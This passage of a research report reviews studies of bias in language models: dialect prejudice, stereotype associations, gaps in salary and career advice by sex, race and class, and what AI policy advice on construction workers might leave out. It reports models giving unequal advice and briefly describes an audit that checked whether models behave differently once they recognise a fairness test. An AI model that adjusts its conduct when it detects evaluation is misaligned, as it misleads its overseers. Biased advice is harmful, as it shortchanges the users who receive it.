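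Token counts are also ambiguous because a model may use extra reasoning to check itself. This could explain Claude's reversed result, if stereotypical pairings led it to reason about bias. Apsel and Jones's results for a later Claude model, Opus 4.1, are compatible with this explanation. Its average score on 15 stereotypes fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when they switched reasoning on. The score for OpenAI fell from 0.41 to 0.13, though that comparison used two different models. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and it did not reduce the associations of the neutral verbs in any model. Reasoning seems to reduce an association only in some models, and only where post-training has taught them that the association is objectionable.

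A longer chain of reasoning can thus accompany either a fairer or a more prejudiced answer. The models Lee and Lai tested are older than those now in use (Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025), so their results are better evidence that such patterns can persist after post-training than of how current models behave.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Post-training has done less to reduce prejudice triggered by the way someone writes. In the classic experiment, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models, the newest of them GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Nature, 2024). One text began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up".

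The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. Tests with other dialects and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

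Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on human feedback. They scored the adjectives that each model linked to African Americans for favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2. When race was explicit, the score rose from 0.22 to 1.05, but when the models were given only text in African American English, it barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues suggested that the feedback data contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of this dialect and of Standard American English alike. Post-training may even have rewarded the prejudice, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which reward models tended to disfavour text in African American English.

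Later experiments found the same problem in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on pairs of texts that differed only in dialect. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the African American English version professional, and about 30 points less likely to call its writer hireable. All 19 models showed both gaps. The gap in professional tone may reflect how employers see informal writing, but that is a weaker excuse for the 16 models that also rated the writers less intelligent. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, all written by Törnberg for the study, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to ordinary writing.

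Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on 2,019 pairs of tweets that had the same meaning in the two dialects. The differences in ratings were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, but grew when they rated both versions together, by 52 per cent on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialect in these side-by-side ratings made the bias worse in two of the three models, which conflicts with the idea that post-training reliably suppresses prejudice when the group is named. Training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others.

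### Do association tests predict what a model does?

Critics of association tests object that a model can learn a stereotype without applying it in its decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argued this about older systems in 2021, and the best recent evidence comes from *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026). The experiment used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Eight models first guessed the social status associated with each surname. They then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence presented under different surnames.

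Seven of the eight models clearly associated the elite names with higher status than common names. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated them 62 points higher in status on a 100-point scale, yet its scores for candidates who differed only in name were 0.01 points apart. In five models, any effect on decisions was too small to matter by a standard set in advance, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, which was far from statistically significant.

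Because that correlation comes from only eight models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.8. Estimates from so few models are unstable. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which studied altruism rather than prejudice, found a correlation of −0.63 between associations and behaviour in a pilot with eight models, but 0.22, also not significant, in the full study. The near-absence of bias in the Chilean decisions is therefore firmer evidence than the correlation, though it concerns social class rather than sex or race.

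The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Bai and colleagues, who designed decision tasks around the same stereotypes as their association test. In one task, for example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. With each one-point rise in the association score, the distance from neutral to a perfect stereotype, the odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high.

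The team measured this link only in GPT-4, and its method may have inflated it. The model completed the association test and the decision in the same exchange, so after pairing Julia with "wedding", it may have made its next answer consistent with that pairing. A study of German dialects by Bui and colleagues (2025), which Oldenhof and colleagues summarise, supports the same link less directly. Models associated dialect speakers with traits such as carelessness, and the bias extended to simulated hiring decisions.

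Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of decision each study tested. The Chilean experiment had models score one candidate at a time on relevant evidence, whereas Bai and colleagues made them divide two roles between two people with little other information. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, the bias shrank. GPT-4 agreed 91 per cent of the time that a female student should study science, and 100 per cent of the time that she should study humanities. Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps in side-by-side ratings, which fits this explanation.

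Predicting a model's decisions from its associations can even get the direction of the bias wrong. In a separate part of Törnberg's study, 18 of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as less self-disciplined than people with typically white names, but all 19 rated them as more hireable. Törnberg attributes this to developers training models specifically against discrimination by name in hiring, which is easy to audit, and overcorrecting.

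Requests for policy advice often give a model more freedom than a scoring sheet does. An official who asks for the five main priorities for building sites is asking the model to weigh different groups' needs against each other with little evidence about any of them. Associations seem most likely to affect the answer under these conditions, though none of these experiments asked a model for policy advice.

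## What might a model leave out of advice on construction workers' conditions?

Suppose an official asks a chatbot, "How can government improve conditions for construction workers?" Padmanabhan and MacCarthaigh conjectured that the answer might overlook women. To check, a reader has to know who works in construction and what they need.

### Who works in construction

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 12.1 million people in the US construction industry in 2025, of whom 1.37 million, or 11.3 per cent, were women. About 467,000 of these women had office and administrative support jobs, 410,000 worked in management, business or finance, and 291,000 worked in the building trades. Women held only about 4 per cent of the industry's trade jobs.

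Other counts differ because they define the workforce differently. *Numbers Matter* (2026), from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, puts women at 4.3 per cent of trade workers, including those outside the construction industry and those in mining and other extraction jobs. Their share was 3.1 per cent among carpenters and plumbers, 4.7 per cent among labourers and 11.1 per cent among painters. *Women Employees-To-All Employees Ratio* (2026), a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives 14.4 per cent for May 2026, but it covers only payroll employees and so excludes the many builders who work for themselves. A model could quote any of these figures accurately, but the lower ones are closer to what a woman on a building site experiences.

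Britain has the same split between office and site. *Latest construction workforce figures*, from the building-cost tracking company BCIS, reports that 86 per cent of construction workers were men in the third quarter of 2026, and that about 298,000 were women. Women's share had been 14.8 per cent in the second quarter, down from 15.1 per cent a year earlier, according to Mitsubishi Electric's *Two million challenges*. The best available figure for manual work is older. The GMB trade union analysed official data from August and September 2020 and found that women were 19.3 per cent of white-collar construction workers and 3.6 per cent (about 46,000) of blue-collar ones (CIN Magazine, 2026).

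Immigrants are a much larger group. The National Association of Home Builders' *Which States and Construction Trades Depend the Most on Immigrant Workers?* (2026) reports that they made up a record 26.3 per cent of the US construction workforce in 2024 and one in three workers in the trades. They were 43 per cent of labourers, 53 per cent of roofers and 57 per cent of drywall and ceiling tile installers. The Office for National Statistics estimated that foreign nationals made up about a tenth of construction workers in Britain in 2014–2016, and about a third in London. Those figures predate Brexit and count nationality rather than country of birth.

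Hispanic workers are the largest ethnic minority in US construction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 13.4 per cent of the 32.1 million Hispanic people in non-agricultural work had construction jobs in 2025, which is just over a third of the industry's workforce. Black workers made up 6.6 per cent and Asian workers 2.3 per cent. The National Association of Home Builders' *Hispanics Comprise Nearly One-Third of the Construction Labor Force* (2025), which uses a different survey, gives a Hispanic share of 32 per cent for 2023 and reports that the number of Hispanic workers rose from 2.5 million in 2010 to almost 3.8 million. In Britain, Mitsubishi Electric says the ethnic minority share is lower than women's, which puts it below about 15 per cent.

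By these figures, the construction example applies more broadly than its inventors intended. A plan that assumed American tradespeople were native-born men would be right about the sex of about 96% of them but wrong about where a third of them were born. Someone could defend leaving out women on the grounds that they are few, but that defence does not work for immigrants.

### What a complete answer would cover

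Poorly fitting protective equipment is the clearest example of a problem that a model might leave out. Manufacturers long designed harnesses, gloves and boots around men's bodies. A loose glove can catch in machinery, and a badly fitting harness may not hold its wearer safely in a fall. Since 13 January 2025 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has explicitly required protective equipment on construction sites to fit each worker properly. Its rule for factories and other general workplaces had required this since 1994. OSHA thus left the explicit requirement out of its construction rule for three decades, so the omission did not originate with language models.

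Since 1992, Britain's Personal Protective Equipment at Work Regulations have treated equipment as suitable only if it can fit the wearer correctly. Yet CIN Magazine reports that in May 2026 women in the GMB union were still calling on employers to provide the right equipment. Because the law already requires a correct fit, the useful advice in Britain may concern enforcement, or what public bodies demand of their contractors.

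The same GMB campaign asks for "period dignity", which depends on toilets. In Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 require construction sites to have separate toilets for men and women unless each toilet is in its own lockable room. Where decency requires it, men and women must also have separate changing rooms or use the same ones at different times. The US construction rule sets the number of toilets by the number of workers but, unlike the US rule for general workplaces, does not require separate ones for women. An American official therefore has to consider this gap in the law, while a British official mainly has to check whether sites comply.

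Pregnant construction workers may face risks from lifting, chemicals, vibration and work at height. British employers must assess such risks and, if they cannot remove them, change the worker's conditions or hours, offer her other suitable work, or suspend her on full pay. Self-employed builders, who are common in the industry, have no employer with these duties. The US Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, requires reasonable adjustments but applies only to employers with at least 15 workers, which excludes many small building firms. A complete answer would address these gaps, which general advice to "protect pregnant workers" leaves out.

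IWPR reports that too many women in construction, particularly women of colour, face sexual or racial harassment and discrimination in hiring and promotion. It says these conditions make women less likely than men to finish their apprenticeships and more likely to leave. British employers have had a legal duty to take steps to prevent sexual harassment since October 2024. That duty is harder to enforce where workers change sites every few months and a subcontractor's foreman decides who is hired next, because a woman who complains may not get the next job.

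Building work often starts before nurseries open, which affects anyone who cares for children. In 2023, the US Commerce Department required companies seeking more than $150 million in subsidies for semiconductor factories to plan childcare for construction workers as well as factory staff. In Britain, employees have been able to request flexible hours from their first day in a job since April 2024, although employers can refuse for business reasons. Both measures also benefit fathers, so an answer can cover childcare needs without mentioning women.

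Safety training only helps people who understand it. OSHA has stated since 2010 that employers must train workers in a language and vocabulary they understand, and British construction regulations require safety instructions to be comprehensible. Immigrants make up 43 per cent of American labourers, so language is a significant concern, though many of them speak English well and don't need translation.

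Last, a model might leave out the unequal risk of death. In 2023, the US census of fatal occupational injuries recorded 4.4 deaths per 100,000 full-time-equivalent Hispanic workers, compared with 3.5 for workers overall. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that Hispanic people are far more likely than others to work in construction, which is dangerous for everyone, and this explains part of the gap. To find out whether poor training, weak bargaining power or anything else adds to the risk, an official would need death rates for different groups in the same trade. Men account for more than nine in ten deaths at work in the US, so an answer that discussed only women's needs would miss the deadliest problem in the industry.

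### Why the omission is hard to notice

In an invented example, a model might answer that government should fund more safety inspectors, enforce the rules on work at height, limit exposure to silica dust, make clients pay subcontractors on time, expand apprenticeships, support workers' mental health, require suitable protective equipment, and improve welfare facilities on site. An expert could check all eight recommendations and find nothing wrong, and the official would probably be satisfied.

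Two measures separate the quality this answer has from the one it lacks:

accuracy = sound points made / all points made

coverage = needs addressed / needs that a complete answer would address

All eight points in the invented answer are accurate, so it scores 100 per cent for accuracy. Its coverage is zero if the checklist contains the seven needs described above and a strict reader judges that none of the eight points addresses any of them. Coverage can only be measured with a checklist, and an official who already had one would have less reason to ask for advice.

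General wording makes it harder to tell whether advice covers women's needs. "Suitable protective equipment" could include harnesses in women's sizes, and "welfare facilities" could include lockable toilets. Readers who know about these problems may assume that the phrases cover them, while other readers will fund more of the usual equipment. However, OSHA's rule uses the general phrase "properly fits", which protects women without naming them. A model that cited the rule would have given useful advice, even if a search for the word "women" found nothing.

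A second obstacle is that some omissions are reasonable. A one-page briefing cannot cover everyone, and an official might fairly put falls and dust ahead of a problem that affects 4 per cent of tradespeople. Leaving women out is evidence of bias only if the briefing includes other points that affect fewer people or do them less harm. For example, lack of space would not explain the omission if the eighth recommendation were a national award for tidy sites.

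The argument from numbers is also circular if working conditions keep women out, as IWPR argues. A government that ranks problems by how many current workers they affect will rank women's problems low and leave them unsolved, so it will find just as few women in the workforce the next time it counts. This matters more if the government wants to recruit women. In its campaign, for example, the GMB presents women as vital to replacing the half a million British construction workers it expects to leave within 10 to 15 years. To recruit women, a government also needs to consider those who left the industry or never joined, whom a count of current workers leaves out.

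### The nearest evidence

No published experiment seems to have tested whether current models leave groups out when they answer this question. The earlier arithmetic about eight-point answers only illustrated how a model could leave women out. The real rate of omission may be quite different, partly because a current chatbot's long, structured answer can cover more than eight points.

The study closest to this subject is *The Ethical Compass of the Machine* (Azie and Meng, 2025), which gave models 12 dilemmas from construction management, such as whether to hire the cheapest subcontractor despite its poor safety record, or whether to keep to a deadline when inspectors had found unaddressed hazards. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. ChatGPT averaged 4.35, Gemini 4.21 and Llama 3.92. Their fairness scores were slightly lower, at 4.25, 4.10 and 3.85.

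These good marks are weak evidence about what a model might leave out. One dilemma concerned a junior employee's harassment complaint against an admired senior colleague, and another a hiring tool that favoured candidates of one ethnic background. Both scenarios stated the problem, so the model only had to respond to it. None of the 12 dilemmas dealt with equipment that fits, toilets, pregnancy, childcare or the language of safety training. The scoring guide gave full marks for fairness to an answer that "equitably considers all stakeholders", so a rater who did not think of tradeswomen could give full marks to an answer that ignored them.

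The study also has faults. It reports scores for three models, but its total of 72 answers (12 dilemmas, two models, three repeats) covers only two. Accountability appears in the results, yet it is not one of the seven qualities on the scoring checklist. No human manager answered the same questions, so nobody can tell whether a score of 4.25 is better or worse than the advice a firm would otherwise get.

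More tellingly, Azie and Meng found that the models gave generic answers, which rarely cited specific UK regulations, and had trouble weighing commercial pressures against ethical ones. Most of the needs described above depend on such legal details. For example, the US toilet rule lacks a provision that the British one has, and the American pregnancy law does not cover firms with fewer than 15 workers. A generic answer would recommend better facilities and more support in both countries, and miss what each government could change. Azie and Meng also interviewed 12 construction professionals, ten of whom raised bias or fairness. One project manager, who said the industry was already fighting prejudice in hiring and subcontracting, wanted assurance that AI would not bring old biases back.

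The work closest in method is by Voutyrakou and Skordoulis, who in August 2025 published four policy experiments on GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, comparing prompts that mentioned gender with prompts that did not. This comparison is the right starting point because it can separate what a model can produce when asked about gender from what it includes without being asked. But the two systems are closely related, since Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and newer models have since surpassed both. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the answer to a prompt that didn't mention gender was any worse than an official's own first draft.

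Farming has a similar problem, since advisers may picture farmers as men, as they do builders. Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo (2025), in *Assessment of how well Large Language Models (LLMs) answer questions*, examined how models handle questions about gender equality and women's empowerment. They work at research centres of CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, and are interested in chatbots because they could bring timely advice in plain language to farmers in remote places and to marginalised groups whom ordinary advisory services do not reach. Even an incomplete answer may be an improvement for a woman who has no adviser.

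Their questions, however, are about gender from the start. Testing what a model knows about women when asked is useful, because a model that fails will not do better unprompted. But a model could pass and still respond to an ordinary question about fertiliser as if every farmer owned the land and controlled the household's money.

### A test that would settle it

A proper test would start with a fixed checklist, written before anyone sees an answer. Tradeswomen's organisations, migrant workers' groups, safety inspectors and contractors could draw it up together, which would make it harder to dismiss as one side's wish list. It should include falls, dust, pay and other general problems as well as the seven needs described here. It also needs clear rules on what counts, because so much depends on how specific the wording is:

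| Need | Too general to count | Specific enough to count |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Provide suitable equipment | Stock harnesses, gloves and boots that fit women |
| Toilets and changing rooms | Improve welfare facilities | Require lockable toilets with sanitary bins |
| Pregnancy | Support workers' health | Offer safer duties or paid leave during pregnancy |
| Harassment | Promote a culture of respect | Set up a complaints route outside the worker's own crew |
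| Hours and childcare | Improve work-life balance | Fund childcare that opens before early shifts |
| Safety training | Expand training | Train workers in languages they understand |
| Unequal risk of death | Reduce fatal accidents | Publish death rates by group within each trade |

Researchers would then send several current models at least three versions of the question: a neutral one, one that adds "including women", and one that adds "including migrant workers". A fourth version naming a group unrelated to the checklist, such as apprentices, would show whether any added detail makes the answers longer and more thorough. All versions should ask for the same number of points, since a longer answer covers more needs by chance. The researchers would also have to vary the wording and test each model with and without web search, because a chatbot that searches may find a tradeswomen's report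 it would not otherwise have used.

The number of repeats matters more than it may seem. Suppose a model mentions women's equipment in 20 per cent of its answers to the neutral question. The approximate margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of answers that mention the point, and n is the number of answers. The margin is about 8 percentage points with 100 answers and about 4 with 400. With 10 answers it is about 25, so the result is nearly useless. A journalist or developer who asks a chatbot only once learns very little from whether the answer mentions women.

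Raters should score the answers without knowing which version of the question produced them. They should also record which advice disappears when the question names a group. In an early experiment with ChatGPT, *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?* (2023) found that including gender in a prompt could seemingly trigger a standard response about diversity and equality, which sometimes displaced everything else. Current models may no longer do this. If they still do, adding "including women" to the construction question could produce advice on mentoring but none on scaffolding, which women who work on scaffolds also need.

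The most important comparison is with briefs written by officials who have never worked on construction policy. They would answer the same question at the same length, without a chatbot, and the same raters would score their briefs. Comparing a chatbot's answer with published government strategies would be unfair, because those strategies follow months of consultation, whereas a chatbot's answer usually replaces a first draft or a quick search.

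If the models' answers to the neutral question covered women's and migrants' needs as often as the officials' briefs did, the models would be no worse than the people they assist, although both might still be poor. If the models' answers covered those needs less often, the conjecture would be right for those models. Answers to the version that names women would help to explain any gap. If they included many more relevant points, that would mean the model had the knowledge but had not used it. If they included few or no extra points, that would suggest the model lacked the knowledge, in which case asking again would not help much.

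### When a model could widen an official's view

Construction went 30 years without an explicit fit rule, which shows that a human adviser can have the same blind spot as a model. So a model could also supply a point that the official would have missed. *Algorithms in the room* (Mills and Sætra, 2025) offers a way to tell when this is likely. The paper is about sustainable development, but it builds on general research into how organisations and politicians make decisions. It distinguishes two reasons why decision-makers leave out a group's perspective.

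Some perspectives are "omitted, but not opposed". People can consider only so much information, so they rely on whatever comes easily to mind. For example, someone from a rich country who is asked about sustainability may think first of electric cars, because city traffic is easy to picture, and overlook the environmental damage from mining for batteries. The decision-maker has not rejected the missing perspective and might well consider it if doing so were easier.

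Other perspectives are "opposed, whether omitted or not". The decision-maker rejects such a perspective, or would on hearing of it, because it conflicts with their aims, costs too much or would start an argument they want to avoid. Mills and Sætra give the example of compensation for indigenous peoples, which politicians may keep off the agenda because it is unpopular. More information does little in such cases, because the decision-maker would have to adopt different goals or be replaced.

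Poorly fitting safety harnesses probably belong mostly in the first category. Few officials want a carpenter to fall because her harness was made for a larger man, and a sentence in a briefing might be enough to fix the problem. Childcare before early shifts is more mixed, because someone has to pay for it, and so is any proposal to make contractors liable for harassment by their subcontractors. Programmes aimed at women may now face open opposition in the US, where IWPR reports that attacks on diversity policies are discouraging support for women in jobs that few women do. A minister hostile to such a programme would learn nothing new from seeing it listed in a model's advice.

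A model's advice helps an official only if it covers things the official would miss. Suppose that, in 60 per cent of cases, an official leaves out whether safety harnesses fit, and that a model does so equally often. If their omissions were unrelated, both would leave it out in only 36 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.6), so consulting the model would be well worthwhile. If they always left it out in the same cases, the model would add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because models have learned many of the assumptions that officials hold about builders, but have also been trained on trade union reports and safety research that few officials have read.

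An official who would rather not deal with childcare could also point to a long, polished AI-written list that does not mention it, and present a deliberate omission as the result of a neutral search. To outsiders, this would look the same as an honest oversight. Colleagues could find out which it was by adding childcare to the draft and seeing whether anyone takes it out.

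## Do models advise people differently because of their sex or race?

Researchers have mostly tested for differential treatment with audit experiments on advice to individuals about subjects such as pay, careers, purchases and health. In recent models, the clearest differences by sex concern work and family. Differences by race have been small or undetectable in several recent tests, and some of the largest gaps are associated with wealth or housing instead.

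### Negotiating a job offer

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models advise women and men differently. It used 86,000 requests for help with negotiating a job offer. Earlier research on women's negotiations had concentrated on salary, which employers and regulators increasingly monitor. This study also examined terms such as flexible hours and share options, where unequal advice is harder to notice.

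Their first study used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on questions that experienced professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during university courses. The requests differed only in the supposed user's job (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant), age (35 or 45) and stated sex. On average, men were advised to ask for $2,408 more than women, and the figure was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

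The other terms differed too. Women received 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 per cent of those of parental leave, while men received 89 per cent of the mentions of client engagement and 61 per cent of those of share options. Mentions of standard terms such as pensions and health insurance were split almost evenly. These percentages show how the mentions were divided between the sexes, not how often each term came up. For example, women would receive 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support if it came up in 8 of every 100 answers to women and 2 of every 100 answers to men.

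The team preregistered the second study, fixing its hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. It sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This time only a first name and matching pronouns revealed the candidate's sex. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked 25 employment terms, taken from the answers in the first study, by importance.

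All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other two in between. The average gap of $5,820 does not describe any one model well, and Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction, which was the same for all four models. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of the recommendations. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would be higher than one for a woman about 54 per cent of the time at the smallest of these gaps and 65 per cent at the largest, compared with 50 per cent under equal treatment.

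The models also gave men a wider range to bargain over. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

#### Reading the rankings

The team reported the rankings as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 30 per cent chance has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The odds ratio here divides the odds that a term ranks high for women by the odds that it ranks high for men. A ratio of 1 means no difference, a ratio above 1 means the models gave the term more priority for women, and a ratio below 1 means they gave it more priority for men.

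Remote or hybrid work had the highest odds ratio, 2.32. If it appeared among the top five terms on 30 per cent of the lists for men, the odds for men would be 0.43. The odds for women would be 0.43 × 2.32, or about 0.99, which is a chance of about 50 per cent. Women would then be 1.67 times as likely as men to see remote work in the top five, although their odds would be 2.32 times as high. The table applies the same invented starting point of 30 per cent to other terms, but the odds ratios are real.

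| Employment term | Odds ratio | Share of women's lists, if 30% of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 50% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 49% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 41% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 39% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 24% |
| Severance pay | 0.73 | 24% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 21% |
| Share options or other equity | 0.61 | 21% |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. But moving one term up a ranking pushes others down, so some of the 14 terms may have ranked lower for women only because remote work and leave ranked higher, not because the models linked those terms with men. The open answers in the first study did not have this constraint and showed a similar pattern. This makes the problem a minor concern for share options and severance pay, but the first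 study does not resolve it for every term.

To find out whether the differences followed a stereotype, the team asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional breadwinner or caregiver role. It then compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less importance the models tended to give it for men relative to women. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Because there are only 25 terms, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.86 to −0.45, but even −0.45 is a substantial link. The pattern appeared in each of the four models.

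#### Prejudice or a good guess?

One objection is that the models are predicting what people want. If women on average care more about flexible hours than men do, an adviser who mentions flexible hours to a woman will be right more often than one who doesn't.

Born and colleagues argue that assuming a person shares her group's average preferences, when she hasn't stated her own, is discrimination even if the average is correct. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Born and colleagues also argue that preferences adapt to circumstances. They cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly job terms differed less once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. Advice from a model that learned the old preferences could help preserve the circumstances that produced them.

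The objection is somewhat persuasive for remote work and parental leave, but much less so for salary, since a preference for flexible hours is no reason to ask for less money for the same job. A lower target could be sound advice if employers react badly to women who ask for a lot, but a good adviser would explain that risk and let the woman decide whether to take it. She cannot tell that the model has given her a lower figure, because she never sees what it would have told a man.

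A human coach who did not know whether a client had children or wanted to work from home could ask. The experiments deliberately gave the models little information, which left plenty of room for assumptions. Real users who describe their circumstances would probably see smaller gaps.

The study has other limits. All the names in the second study were typical of white Americans, so it did not test how models advise Black or Hispanic women. The requests were in English and concerned professional jobs in the US. The team did not measure what users did with the advice, so nobody knows whether a woman who receives the lower target asks for less. The study also cannot show whether the differences came from the training text, post-training or something else.

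### Names that suggest race

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), the best-known audit of advice by race, tested an older generation of models. The researchers wrote 42 requests for advice or predictions about a named person, such as what first offer to make for a bicycle the person was selling, what salary to offer a new employee, or who would win an election. They combined each request with 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and asked GPT-4 each version 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

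Names associated with white men generally got the best results and those associated with Black women the worst. When the seller of a bicycle or car had a typically Black name, GPT-4 advised the buyer to make a much lower opening offer. Five other models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral gave qualitatively similar results. The main exception was basketball, where the predictions favoured Black athletes. This also fits a stereotype, which suggests that the models' answers reflected associations rather than a general hostility to Black people.

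The experiment varied how much information the prompts contained. One version of the bicycle request included only the seller's name, a second added the make, model and year, and a third also gave the bicycle's estimated value of $500. Including the estimated value made the suggested offers almost identical for every group, and a relevant number removed the gap in most of the other scenarios too. Descriptions without a number reduced some gaps but created a racial gap in offers for a house, and some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

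Because this experiment varied the level of detail within a single study, it is good evidence that models rely on stereotypes when they have little other information. It also helps explain why later audits, which usually supply full case files, have found much less stereotyping.

#### Newer models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job applications, credit files and emergency patients that differed only in the name. They scored each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked four cases against each other. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, chance alone would produce about two false alarms. The models shortlisted 56 per cent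 of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some of the data. Their method measured large gaps well (0.48 of a ranking place when they had planted 0.50) but could not reliably detect the smallest. After adding more data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in the hiring rankings. For loans and emergency care, they could rule out only larger penalties.

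They also checked whether the models were behaving well because they had recognised a test, by asking them afterwards what the request was for. When four applications differed only in names that suggested race, 89 per cent of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. When the applications also varied in quality, only 2 per cent did. The rankings of these varied applications showed no racial gap either, so recognition of the test cannot easily explain the result. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or sex on the same rankings.

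A name may also be too weak a signal of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to guess users' race from the same information they had when giving advice. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 per cent of the time when the request stated their race, but only 9 to 36 per cent of the time from a typically Black first name, depending on the list of names. An audit that relies on names may therefore find equal treatment partly because the model did not recognise the users' race.

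Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million requests to test how much differences in models' advice depend on the way users' race or sex is signalled. Users asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, or whether an employer or landlord had broken the law. The team signalled race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and sex through all of these except dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two signals produced racial gaps in opposite directions, and the same was true of sex. An audit that used only one signal would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of signals in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for sex.

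These reversals are less dramatic than they sound. With millions of requests, even a trivial difference can be statistically reliable, and in the tests with names, the results for Black and white users were close to equal. But the experiment does undermine any general claim that a model "favours" or "disadvantages" Black users. For example, GPT-5.2's salary advice for the same question was on average $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than white. Several other audits also find gaps that favour women or minorities.

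The size of the effect also depends on how a prompt signals identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that highly explicit statements of identity produced larger differences between groups than subtler signals did. This seems to conflict with the idea that models are more cautious when a prompt mentions race, which was one reason Salinas and colleagues used names. They can both be true, since a model may refuse to insult a group and still tailor its advice to assumptions about what the group needs.

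### Class can matter more

In February 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), part of DSIT, the department Peter Kyle later led, published an early government experiment on biased advice. Its staff invented teenagers with various hobbies, personalities and academic interests, and had a language model recommend careers to them as a friend would. For each teenager, they changed only the sex or the parents' occupations, which served as a sign of class.

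In the published example, the teenager was interested in French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. When they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent. The odds ratio for diplomat is about 89, far larger than the 2.32 for remote work.

That comparison makes the finding look stronger than the evidence supports, because the institute chose one striking example and gave no average. It reported that the advice could also be biased by sex but published no figure. It did not name the model, which must be several generations old by now. It had prepared the work as a demonstration for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and did not claim that it was rigorous. The result is best read as early proof that such gaps could be very large. It also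 shows how reasonable the unequal advice can look, since a teenager who likes French and history might be happy as a historian and would have no reason to suspect that the model could have answered differently.

Chilean surnames had almost no effect on models' scores for applicants, perhaps because they signalled class only indirectly and the models had evidence of each applicant's merits. In this case, the request included the parents' jobs but no information about which career was right.

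### Medical recommendations

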